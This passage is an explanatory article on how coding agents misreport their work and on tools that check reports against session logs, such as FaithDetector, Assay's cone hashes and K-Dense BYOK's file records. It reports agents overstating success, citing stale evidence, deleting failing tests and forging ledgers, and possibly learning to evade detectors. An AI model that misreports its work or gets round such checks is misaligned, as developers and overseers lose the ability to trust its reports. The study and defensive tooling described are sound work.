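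The citation doesn't show whether the tests ran on the final version of the code. In the date repair, the agent edited `export.py` after its test run, so the cited output would be real but out of date. OpenAI's instructions partly dealt with this by requiring Codex, after its last change, to run every check listed in AGENTS.md, a file where developers can leave instructions for agents. But the citation contains neither a time nor a hash of the tested files, so a reader still has to search the log for later edits. The model also chose which output to cite and wrote the line numbers itself, which makes a terminal citation a declared link. A report could therefore cite a passing run and omit a failing one.

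It is unclear whether current versions of Codex still cite the terminal in this way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI guidance, consulted on 1 October 2026, that agents should report the commands they ran and the results. The sample prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* requires exact file and line citations for each problem Codex finds. Neither source shows whether Codex still links its claims about tests to the output. Without that link, the reader has to find the command in the log.

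### How researchers built SWE-chat

SWE-chat is a public collection of real coding sessions that includes both the agents' reports and the logs behind them. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) built it from the checkpoints that Entire saves in public repositories. Their program searches GitHub for repositories with checkpoints, downloads the transcripts, and sorts them into tables of prompts, replies, tool calls and results. They include only repositories whose licences allow redistribution, and use software to remove personal details and passwords before release.

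The April 2026 release covered 205 repositories. By September, the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69 per cent of the sessions used Claude Code, and about 16 per cent came from Entire's own repository.

These sessions probably make agents look better than they are, because if a developer throws away an agent's work, there may be no commit and so no public log. The developers are also early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and the collection contains no private company code. The paper describes reading checkpoints from Entire's older storage branch. A program that checked only that branch would miss recently enabled repositories.

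### Objections in 20,574 sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat's first release, and the rest were chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and published. GPT-5.4 read each session and picked out episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. A second pass removed almost half of the episodes because the transcript didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of those and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

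In 22.58 per cent of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work, typically by claiming success too early. The episodes are all cases where something went wrong, so this figure doesn't show how often agents' reports are false. An episode also counted only if the developer objected in the conversation, so the figures omit cases where the developer believed a false report or fixed the code without saying so.

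Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so false reports may not have become more frequent. Some of the growth may also come from a shift towards command-line sessions, which were concentrated in the later months. Misreporting accounted for 26.66 per cent of episodes in those sessions and 20.36 per cent in code editors. Within each group, the increase was small enough to be chance.

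### What unfaithful reports get wrong

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a closer study of false reports in SWE-chat. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes further than the agent's records support. (In studies of citations, the same word describes an answer that didn't depend on its cited source.)

They began with 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreporting. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem. Two authors compared the claims with the records and classified 339 of them. The records weren't good enough to classify another 56.

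| Category | Claims | What the report gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Completeness (110), behaviour under certain conditions (71), a working result inferred from an intermediate step (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Results of checks (21), actions taken (13), quantities (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Causes nobody had established (25), incorrect technical rules (17) |
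| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The object it concerns (13), the version it concerns (12), its source (3) |

The counts add up to more than 339 because a claim can have several faults.

Most overstated claims came alongside real work. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page specified a limit of 100 in its own requests, so the new default had no effect. Another agent tested a plugin in isolation, using a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Each agent could have accurately cited its code change or test, but the citation wouldn't have supported the larger claim.

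Showing the evidence beside the claim would have helped more with some misreported observations. One agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting problems, and kept only the line of output showing that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." That line shows the check finished, but Biome can print it even after finding problems. A later run found a formatting error.

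Misattributed evidence is closely related to stale evidence. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the successful health check was for an older commit. Another agent reported that its fix was already in a merged pull request, but that pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

A wrong explanation can be harder to catch because the code may still work. In one project where the audio wasn't playing, a helper agent suggested that one audio component might be failing to pass on its signal. In its final report, the main agent stated this as the established cause. A developer who believed it might keep avoiding a component that was never at fault.

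The 69.3 per cent figure is based on mistakes that users noticed and agents then admitted. Users soon discover that a feature doesn't work but may never notice a wrong explanation, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims.

### When 225 tests passed but the push went to the wrong branch

In one case, the agent's report was misleading even though the test results were real. A user wanted changes merged into an existing pull request from a contributor's fork (the contributor's own copy of the repository). The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done."

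| What "Done" implied | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| The agent merged the changes | It had created a merge commit |
| The tests passed | All 225 had passed |
| The agent pushed its work | The push succeeded, but to a new branch in the main repository |
| The pull request contained the merge | The pull request still pointed to an older commit in the fork |

The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent pushed to a branch with the expected name, but the pull request didn't change. The agent eventually found that it had been pushing to the wrong repository. It connected to the contributor's fork, pushed the merge commit there, and confirmed that the pull request contained that commit and could merge cleanly.

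Comparing the hash of the merge commit with that of the latest commit in the pull request would have revealed this mistake. A program could make this comparison before allowing the agent to say that it had updated the pull request. A citation to the terminal output showing 225 passing tests would not have revealed the mistake. Since the agent had the right code in the wrong place, a hash linking the test run to the code would not have revealed it either.

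An accurate report would have included both the successes and the problem: "Merged the changes, and 225 tests pass. The pull request still points to the old commit." The user would then have known what was left to do.

### Follow-up costs and frequency

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after users challenged such claims. The follow-up included checking the claim, correcting the report, finishing or repairing the work, and testing it again.

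| Per case | Mean | Median | Highest tenth starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded response and execution time | 12.71 minutes | 5.57 minutes | 32.31 minutes |

The times leave out the gap between an agent's output and the user's next message, so they exclude most of the time users spent reading, testing and typing. But much of the work, such as the missing push to the contributor's fork, would have been necessary even after an accurate report. The table therefore shows the time spent dealing with these cases, and the time added by the false statements alone is unknown.

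Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 per cent of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90 per cent in other sessions. The figure was still 30.71 per cent without the messages that first raised each problem. Broken software also annoys people, so the difference isn't necessarily due to the reports.

To estimate how common the problem is, the researchers took one report each from a fresh random sample of sessions, whether or not the user had objected. Of the 435 work reports they kept, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 33 to 42 per cent. Of the 162 reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

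The 37 per cent includes small mistakes, such as a wrong count in an otherwise usable comparison, so it doesn't mean that over a third of the tasks failed. The researchers couldn't settle every claim, and they counted a report as unfaithful only if they found at least one faulty claim. One author made the annotations and another verified them, which is a weaker check than two independent readings.

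### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which automatically looks for unfaithful claims. It is given the complete work report and the relevant conversation and tool records from before the report, but not the user's later objections or the agent's admissions. It uses GPT-6 Astra and the four categories above to list the checkable claims, compare each with the records, and return a verdict with the evidence and a reason.

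The baseline used the same model, reports and records, but received only the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The paper gives rates, which correspond to these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms on 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

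The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of unfaithful claims the detector found. FaithDetector found 421 unfaithful claims, missed 63 and raised 42 false alarms, so its F1 for unfaithful claims is 2 × 421 / (2 × 421 + 42 + 63), or 88.91 per cent. The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.21 per cent. Macro-F1 is the average of the two.

In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the error, but the baseline didn't.

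FaithDetector can also be too strict. In one case, an agent reported that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The records showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command succeeded in the same directory. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked afterwards that the file existed. The annotators' rule seems more practical, because a user who receives many such alarms will start to ignore them. Direct confirmation may still be worth requiring for a deployment or a security check.

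The scores may somewhat overstate the detector's performance. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations may share its errors, and a claim that nobody extracted from a report couldn't count as a miss. They recommend using FaithDetector to direct a reviewer's attention. They also warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector could teach the agents to evade it.

Even a perfect comparison of a work report with the session log would not show whether the agent withheld effort, because the log records only what the agent did.

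### Pull-request descriptions that don't match the code

Many reviewers see only the pull request, which contains the agent's description and the code but usually no session log. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions with the code in 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents from the AIDev dataset.

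They gave each description a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope score measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type score measures whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, changed. The task-type score measures whether the description's wording fits the kind of work, such as a bug fix. Total scores below 0.61 counted as highly inconsistent. A description that claims new tests when no test file changed could score 0 on file types and 1 on the other two measures, for a total of 0.6, which is just below the threshold.

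By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7 per cent) were highly inconsistent. On 600 pull requests that people had labelled, the method found 55 per cent of the clearly misleading descriptions, and 26 per cent of its alarms were wrong, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher than 1.7 per cent. Of 432 at least partly inconsistent descriptions classified separately by hand, 45.4 per cent claimed changes that weren't in the code, 22.0 per cent left out significant changes, and 18.8 per cent were generic or unfinished.

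Maintainers accepted 28.3 per cent of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0 per cent of the others. Copilot accounts for much of this gap. It produced 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, and maintainers accepted only eight of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates would be about 62 and 82 per cent.

It is also unclear whether the descriptions caused the rejections. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of these requests were abandoned attempts. A maintainer would reject a pull request with no code even if its description were accurate. The link between inconsistency and rejection remained after the researchers adjusted for agent, task type and change size, but those adjustments don't identify unfinished work.

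This method can't check a claim such as "All tests pass", because the changed code doesn't show what the agent ran. It would also miss the push to the wrong branch if the description matched the agent's code.

### Controlled tests with few overclaims

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports more favourable results. Dhuri gave four agents three-step tasks in small web applications and graded the results with tests the agents couldn't see. The command records were readable for two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex. Both ran tests before their final message in every one of 288 steps, though this doesn't show that the tests came after the last edit.

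The four agents claimed completion in 209 final messages. In 11 of those cases (5.3 per cent), fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. All 11 came from Codex CLI in four repositories that contained a file of coding rules. Under one rule, agents had to require a unique key with any request that a client might send twice, so that the request would take effect only once. Codex added this requirement to parts of the application that the task hadn't mentioned. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed.

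Codex's own tests passed, and Codex said in the message Dhuri prints that the new key was required. A reader could fairly object to calling such work complete, but Codex accurately reported what it had built and tested. The disagreement was over what the task required.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the files they changed and the commands they ran. It tested 14 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with 18 short runs each. In 12 of those runs, the agent had a chance to take a shortcut that only looked like a solution. Most combinations had no runs in which the agent took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. The study also counted runs with any of three reporting failures: claiming that tests passed without running any, not mentioning a destructive command, and saying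 almost nothing after editing files. Gemini CLI had five such runs out of 18 and Claude Code had two, while most combinations had none.

Running tests is only weak evidence that the work is right. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 requests that agents had failed. The agents had run tests in 99.7 per cent of them. In 61.3 per cent, the last test run passed and the agent then claimed success; a separate implementation of the same counting rules gave 56.3 per cent. Because the sample contains only failures, these figures don't measure how often agents wrongly claim success in general.

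### Why the rates differ

The studies use different units and compare the reports with different things:

| Study | What it compares | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Every checkable claim with the session records | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.24% |
| Gong and colleagues | A description with the changed code | Pull requests with a low consistency score | 1.7% |
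| Dhuri | A claim of completion with hidden tests | Completion claims where under half of the tests passed | 5.3% |
| *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* | An agent's last test run and closing messages, after a known failure | Failures with passing tests and a claim of success | 61.3% |

A report with more claims has more chances to contain a false one. The reports in FaithDetector's test had an average of nearly six classified claims. If each claim had an independent 8 per cent chance of being unfaithful, about 39 per cent of six-claim reports would contain at least one unfaithful claim. The actual share was higher, at 21 per cent (484 of 2,356 claims), but the unfaithful claims were concentrated in fewer reports.

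The threshold for counting a problem matters too. Dhuri's measure does not count a completion claim as a problem if 60 per cent of the hidden tests pass, although the work could still be seriously flawed. Yang and colleagues would count a single wrong number. Even studies of the same dataset can differ widely. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8 per cent of SWE-chat sessions.

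The tasks also differ. Dhuri and Parikh's agents worked in small repositories on short, well-defined tasks. Many of the false claims in SWE-chat concerned a web page, a live service or a pull request, where a passing local test proves much less. Longer and harder tasks leave more room for unsupported claims. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build complete new agents. Delivered agents that had scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples available during development averaged only 9.9 on new cases. Some coding agents also claimed to have finished when their own records showed otherwise.

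The high rate in SWE-chat and the low rates in the small experiments therefore don't contradict each other. The SWE-chat rate is probably the better guide to how carefully a developer using an agent on a real project needs to read its reports, although newer models may do better.

### Asking for evidence in the report

Agents often leave out the evidence a reviewer needs unless someone asks for it. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) tested this with 64 runs on small programming tasks. Some prompts resembled ordinary requests from a colleague, while others set out the agent's permissions and the evidence its report had to include.

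| Included in the report | Ordinary request | Explicit requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% |
| Commands run | 7% | 70% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% |

The code passed the hidden checks in all 64 runs, so the extra requirements didn't make it more correct. With the requirements, the agents processed 13 per cent more text and took 38 per cent longer to run. Model reviewers rated the evidence better in 22 of 30 matched pairs of runs and worse in none, but the study had no human reviewers.

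An agent can make a correct change but report it inaccurately. One agent in the study wrote that it had fixed four failing login tests when only two had been failing. Two of the three reviewers noticed the error. Schmalbach recommends always asking for a list of the changed files, the reasons for the changes, and the tests run. For work that is more than trivial, Schmalbach also recommends asking for known limitations and remaining risks.

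For claims that affect what a team merges or deploys, Yang and colleagues recommend that the report also name the exact version, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and what remains unchecked. Nobody has tested whether such reports lead developers to make better decisions. But these reports would make automatic checking easier, because a program can look up a named commit or command in the log much more reliably than it can interpret a message like "Done."

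## Assay and K-Dense BYOK: marking evidence stale when its subject changes

An agent's work report can be accurate when written and misleading a day later. Suppose a project's tests passed on Monday and somebody edited the code on Tuesday. Monday's result is still an accurate record of that run, but it supports "All tests pass" only if the edit didn't touch anything those tests rely on. With Copilot, Entire, Git AI and Agent Trace, a reviewer has to work this out from the session log.

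*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a tool that compares hashes to determine whether evidence is stale. K-Dense BYOK, a research assistant for scientists, applies a similar idea to data files and figures.

### Choosing what to hash

Storing a hash of the tested code with the test result lets a tool check later whether the result is stale. The difficulty is deciding how much code the hash should cover.

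Assay hashes the tested module, which is a directory, together with everything it depends on, directly or through other modules. Tiwari and colleagues call this set the module's dependency cone. Hashing only the module would miss changes to the code it uses. If Assay hashed the whole project, correcting a help page would make every test result stale.

Assay finds the dependencies by reading the import statements in each file. It then computes two hashes for each module *m*, where H is a hash function and d₁ to dₖ are the modules that *m* imports directly:

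```
content(m) = H(path and hash of every file in m, in sorted order)
cone(m)    = H(m, content(m), cone(d₁), ..., cone(dₖ))
```

Each module's cone hash includes the cone hashes of the modules it depends on, so it reflects the whole chain of dependencies. When modules import each other in a circle, Assay hashes them together and gives them all the same cone hash.

The example below uses a toy hash that a reader can check by hand. A module's cone hash is the last two digits of its content hash plus three times the sum of its direct dependencies' cone hashes. The project has shared date functions, an invoice module, the export module from the date repair, and a customer portal that offers the exports. On Tuesday, an agent edits `export`, changing its content hash from 47 to 51.

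| Module | Imports | Content hash | Cone hash on Monday | Cone hash on Tuesday | Monday's test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dates` | Nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 | Fresh |
| `invoices` | `dates` | 30 | 66 | 66 | Fresh |
| `export` | `dates` | 47, then 51 | 83 | 87 | Stale |
| `portal` | `export` | 65 | 14 | 26 | Stale |

For `export`, Monday's value is 47 + 3 × 12 = 83. For `portal`, it is 65 + 3 × 83 = 314, which leaves 14. Nobody edited `portal`, so hashing that module alone would wrongly leave its test result marked fresh. An edit to `dates` would have made all four results stale.

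The test result goes into a record called a claim. With invented values and simplified field names, the claim for `export` might look like this:

```json
{
  "claim": "tests-pass",
  "subjects": {"export": "83"},
  "command": "pytest tests/test_export.py",
  "exit_code": 0,
  "output_hash": "e41b07c2",
  "tests_run": 6,
  "made_by": "coding_agent",
  "time": "2026-06-08T15:20:41Z"
}
```

The exit code is a number a program returns when it finishes, and 0 means success. Assay takes the exit code and output from the command itself, not from the agent's account of it. If the command fails, Assay keeps the record and marks the claim as failed.

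The hashes come from the files, not from Git's commits, so squashing or rebasing commits doesn't change them as long as the files in the cone stay the same. If the agent undoes Tuesday's edit, the cone hash returns to 83 and Monday's result becomes fresh again.

### Why the comparison works, and when it fails

Tiwari and colleagues prove that cone hashes are sound and minimal. Soundness means that a claim becomes stale if anything in its cone changes. A changed file alters its module's content hash, which alters the cone hashes of that module and every module that depends on it. Minimality means that a claim stays fresh if nothing in its cone changes, because the same inputs produce the same hash. Both proofs assume that two different inputs never produce the same hash, which is a safe assumption for a modern hash function but not for the toy one.

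Minimality applies to the code's text, not its behaviour. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment makes the tests stale for every module above it, even though the program runs as before.

Editing a module makes all claims about that module and the modules that depend on it stale, and no others. Before editing anything, an agent can therefore list the checks it will have to repeat.

This all depends on a correct map of the dependencies. Assay parses Python, but by default it searches code in other languages for text that looks like an import. It can miss modules that a program loads by name at runtime and code that another program generates. If `portal` found `export` through a name in a settings file, Assay might record no link between them, and Monday's result for `portal` would stay marked fresh after `export` changed. Tiwari and colleagues call the pattern matching the largest source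 of unsoundness and recommend using each language's own tools to list dependencies.

Even a perfect map of imports leaves out some of what a test result depends on. Code doesn't import its tests, so a claim that covers only `export` would stay fresh if somebody rewrote the tests in another directory. Listing the test directory as a second subject of the claim would fix this. An upgrade to an installed library can also break working code without changing any file in the cone.

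### The check before a merge

Assay includes a merge check, which uses no language model. It decides how much evidence a change needs from the number and share of modules affected and from the highest risk score among them:

risk = ½ × min(1, commits in the last 90 days / 20) + ½ × min(1, modules that import it / 10)

A module with 10 recent commits and 10 importers scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The requirements increase in four levels:

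| Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Passing tests for the changed modules |
| 1 | Passing tests for every affected module |
| 2 | Also a code-style check and a search for leaked passwords in the changed modules, with a critical review |
| 3 | Also a person's approval |

The thresholds are the designers' judgement, and a team can change them.

Each required result must be fresh and come from a command that succeeded. A reviewer other than the agent that made the claim must have accepted it. The test command must look like a real test runner and produce some output. The number of tests run must not fall below the number in earlier evidence for the same code unless a person approves the drop. This rule targets agents that delete a failing test to get a clean result. It wouldn't catch an agent that replaced six real tests with six empty ones, because the count would still be six. Tiwari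 and colleagues suggest tracking individual tests as a later improvement.

The check also requires a valid signature on every line of the ledger, the file that holds the claims and reviews. Assay uses HMAC, in which the same secret key creates and verifies signatures. The check detects any line altered without the key, but an agent that can read the key can forge the whole ledger. The designers recommend giving the key only to the separate process that runs the agent's commands, though Assay doesn't enforce this. Outside audits are also awkward, because an auditor needs the key to check signatures and could use it to forge them.

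Fresh, signed evidence can still be poor. A reviewer can accept weak tests, and two models from the same provider may overlook the same fault. In the date repair, Assay would have forced a new test run after the agent tidied the file. That run would have passed, because none of the tests covered the last day of a period.

### Trials on five public projects

Tiwari and colleagues compared the three ways of hashing on Express, Flask, Gin, Axum and FastAPI, five public toolkits for building web software. They gave each module one claim. A script chose four modules at random, treated them as edited, and counted the claims each method would recheck. It repeated this 100 times for each project.

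| Project | Modules | Rechecked with cone hashes | Rechecked with module hashes | Needed rechecks missed by module hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 57.1% | 29.3% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 22.7% |

A hash of the whole project would have triggered a recheck of every claim after each change. Cone hashes triggered rechecks of between 7.9 and 81.9 per cent of claims, while module hashes missed 23 to 68 per cent of the necessary rechecks.

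The figures for missed rechecks appear to be averages over the 100 trials, so a trial that affected a few modules counts as much as one that affected nearly all of them. The missed share is higher when the trials are pooled. In FastAPI, 7.9 per cent of claims needed rechecking and module hashes caught only 2.1 per cent of claims, so they missed about 73 per cent of the rechecks needed. The same calculation gives 93 per cent for Axum.

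The saving for FastAPI is probably smaller in everyday use. Most of its modules are documentation examples that nothing else depends on, so a randomly chosen module is usually one of those. Developers work on the central `fastapi` package far more often. It had 38 commits in 90 days, and an edit to it affects 177 of the 195 modules. For Gin, four edits touch more than half the project, so no method could save much.

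Calculating the hashes takes much less time than rerunning the tests. Assay took about half a second to index FastAPI's 1,142 files from scratch and about a tenth of a second after one edit.

To test the merge check, the team ran 12 scripted scenarios on a small Python project. The check allowed all three honest changes and blocked all nine bad ones. The bad cases included a test run from before the edit, an agent approving its own claim, a forged ledger entry, a fake test command and a deleted test. The same people wrote the scripts and designed the defences, so the result shows that the rules work as intended but not that they would stop a new trick.

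None of these experiments used a language model, so they don't show whether agents produce better code with Assay or how often a real agent would try to get around it. Tiwari and colleagues plan to study the first question separately.

### K-Dense BYOK's record of research files

A scientist's notes can go stale in the same way as a test result. Suppose a research agent draws a chart of the ferry's passenger numbers and writes in its notebook, "Numbers fell steadily after the fare rise." The next day it fixes a bug in the script and saves a new chart under the same file name. The note now refers to a chart that may show something else.

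K-Dense BYOK ("bring your own keys") is a free, open-source program that runs on a scientist's own computer with a language model of their choice. A recorder outside the agent writes one line to a log for each action the agent takes. The line lists the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files read or written, with a hash of each file's contents. The agent has no tool for writing to this log.

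The program uses the hashes to report each file as current, stale or unverified. It also flags any notebook entry older than the latest version of a file it cites, so it would flag the note about the ferry chart. For a file larger than 512 megabytes, the recorder keeps only the size and the time of the last change, and a match on those doesn't count as proof that the contents are the same.

The recorder can't track what happens inside a script, so it compares the project folder before and after each command. If two commands finish before it has compared the folder, it can't determine which one changed a file, so it labels the link "inferred" instead of "observed". A link based only on the agent's statement is labeled "declared", and the program never upgrades it. These labels closely match the three kinds of link in Wang and colleagues' survey.

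A result marked "current" may not be repeatable. The log omits random seeds and the versions of Python and its libraries, so running the same script on the same data could produce a different chart. It also omits work done on remote computers. The developers compared K-Dense BYOK with two commercial research platforms, but they scored only the finished files, so the comparison doesn't show how often the stale labels are right.

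The agent corrects a notebook entry by adding a new one. The old entry stays visible, with a line through it and a link to its replacement. A hypothesis's status comes from the most recent observation that supports or refutes it. The status doesn't depend on whether that observation's files are still current, so a hypothesis could remain "supported" because of a chart that the agent has since replaced.

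The separation between agent and recorder is incomplete because the agent's commands run with the scientist's own permissions and the log is a plain text file in the project folder. The operating system wouldn't stop a faulty or malicious command from altering the log.

### What a hash chain reveals

A hash chain is the usual way to make such alterations detectable. Each log entry's hash also covers the hash before it, as with Git's commits:

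hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1))

The protection has limits, and the documentation for *arcaeon ledger*, a small tool for keeping chained logs, is unusually clear about them.

| What someone does | Does checking the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Edits an old entry | Yes |
| Removes, inserts or reorders entries in the middle | Yes |
| Removes the latest entries | No |
| Changes an entry and recalculates every later hash | No |
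| Writes a false entry in the first place | No |
| Writes an entry under someone else's name | No |

An outside witness can expose a shortened or recalculated chain. The program regularly sends its latest hash to someone who doesn't control the log, and an auditor later checks that the log still contains that hash in the right place. Entries added since the program last sent a hash remain unprotected. If a program starts a new chain with each new log file, the witness needs a hash from every file. Otherwise somebody could delete a whole file without breaking the other chains.

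Identifying who wrote an entry requires a signature made with a key that only the writer holds. The chain is still needed, because a log whose lines are signed separately can look valid after someone deletes a line, such as a reviewer's rejection. Assay stores the ledger in Git, so the project's history would normally show the deletion.

Neither method makes a false entry true. *arcaeon ledger* describes a tamper-evident record of a hallucination as "still a hallucination with a checksum". The tool can store a hash of a source so that someone else can fetch the source and check it against the hash, but this works only if the source is still available in the same form. For a web page, this usually requires saving the text.

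### Withdrawing conclusions when their reasons fail

AI researchers faced a similar problem long before language models, in programs that reasoned from assumptions. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores the reasons for each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when those reasons fail. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) lists this work among the forerunners of a newer system that tracks what agents' decisions depend on.

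In Doyle's system, a belief can have several justifications, each listing the other beliefs it needs. The program accepts the belief if at least one justification holds. When an assumption fails, the program checks everything that relied on it and withdraws any belief with no valid justification left. It keeps withdrawn beliefs and their justifications so it can restore them if the assumption holds again. It also has to prevent circular support, in which two beliefs justify each other after their outside evidence is gone.

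A cone hash is cruder because it treats every dependency as necessary. That suits software, where one faulty import can break a program. But if a research claim has two independent sources and loses one, the other can still support it, so marking the claim stale may cause an unnecessary check.

Doyle's justifications can also require that something is *not* believed. In the ferry report, the claim "The fare rise caused the fall" could be accepted only while the record contained no other good explanation. Adding the news that a bridge had opened would withdraw the claim. Stale labels based on comparing hashes would miss this contradicting evidence, because none of the evidence already behind the claim has changed.

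### A retracted source

Suppose the newspaper retracts its article about commuters giving up the ferry because the reporter invented the interviews. A record for part of the ferry report might contain these claims:

| Claim | What supports it | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| A. Fares rose in January. | The article, or the annual report | Still supported |
| B. Passenger numbers fell by 8 per cent. | The spreadsheet and the script | Still supported |
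| C. Most former passengers now drive. | The article | Flagged |
| D. The fare rise put more cars on the harbour road. | B and C together | Flagged |
| E. The council should reverse the fare rise to reduce traffic. | D | Flagged |

A program can produce the last column in four steps:

1. It marks the article as invalid from the date of the retraction and keeps the saved copy.
2. It finds the claims that cite the article, which are A and C.
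3. It checks whether each has another complete set of support. A does, so the search stops there. C doesn't, so the program flags it.
4. It repeats the check for claims that rely on C, and flags D and then E.

A flagged claim may still be true. If the agent finds a council travel survey that confirms C, it can link the survey to C, and the program can clear the flag on C. D and E then regain their support, although somebody should check that the survey supports them as strongly as the article seemed to. If the agent finds nothing, it should remove or weaken all three claims.

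B can stand even if the article led the agent to start its twelve months in January, because the annual report confirms the month.

A newspaper or journal may retract an article in a separate notice and leave the article's text unchanged, in which case the saved copy and the live page still have the same hash. A person or a scheduled program therefore has to look for such notices and enter them in the record.

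### How much work selective rechecking saves

Salas measured the benefit of following recorded dependencies in a simulation of office work. An agent had finished the six tasks needed to approve a new supplier when the company's privacy policy changed. The new policy affected the evidence for only one of them. Salas's system, MATRIX, followed its dependency links and repeated only that task, while the comparison system, which had no such links, repeated all six.

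Over three runs, MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the other system 18. Both had up-to-date work at the end of every run, so the links saved effort but didn't make the outcome more correct. The sixfold saving comes from one invented case in which one task in six depended on the change, and the ratio would differ in other cases. Both systems were also told about the new policy, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have noticed it.

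Another of Salas's experiments shows the danger of relying on rules declared in advance. MATRIX had a rule for deciding whether a set of documents was complete enough for a decision, and it had worked on the cases Salas wrote. Salas then tried it on 30 sets prepared by separate AI agents, while other agents judged the sets' completeness without seeing the rule. The rule correctly blocked all 23 incomplete sets, but it also blocked all seven complete ones, so it did no better than a program that blocks everything.

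That experiment didn't test the dependency links, but people or agents may have to declare those too. A bad claim stays in place if its link is missing, and the whole report gets flagged if there are too many links. When every check can be repeated in a few minutes, repeating them all is safer than trusting the links. Rechecking only the linked claims is more useful when a full repeat would take days and software has recorded the links during the work.
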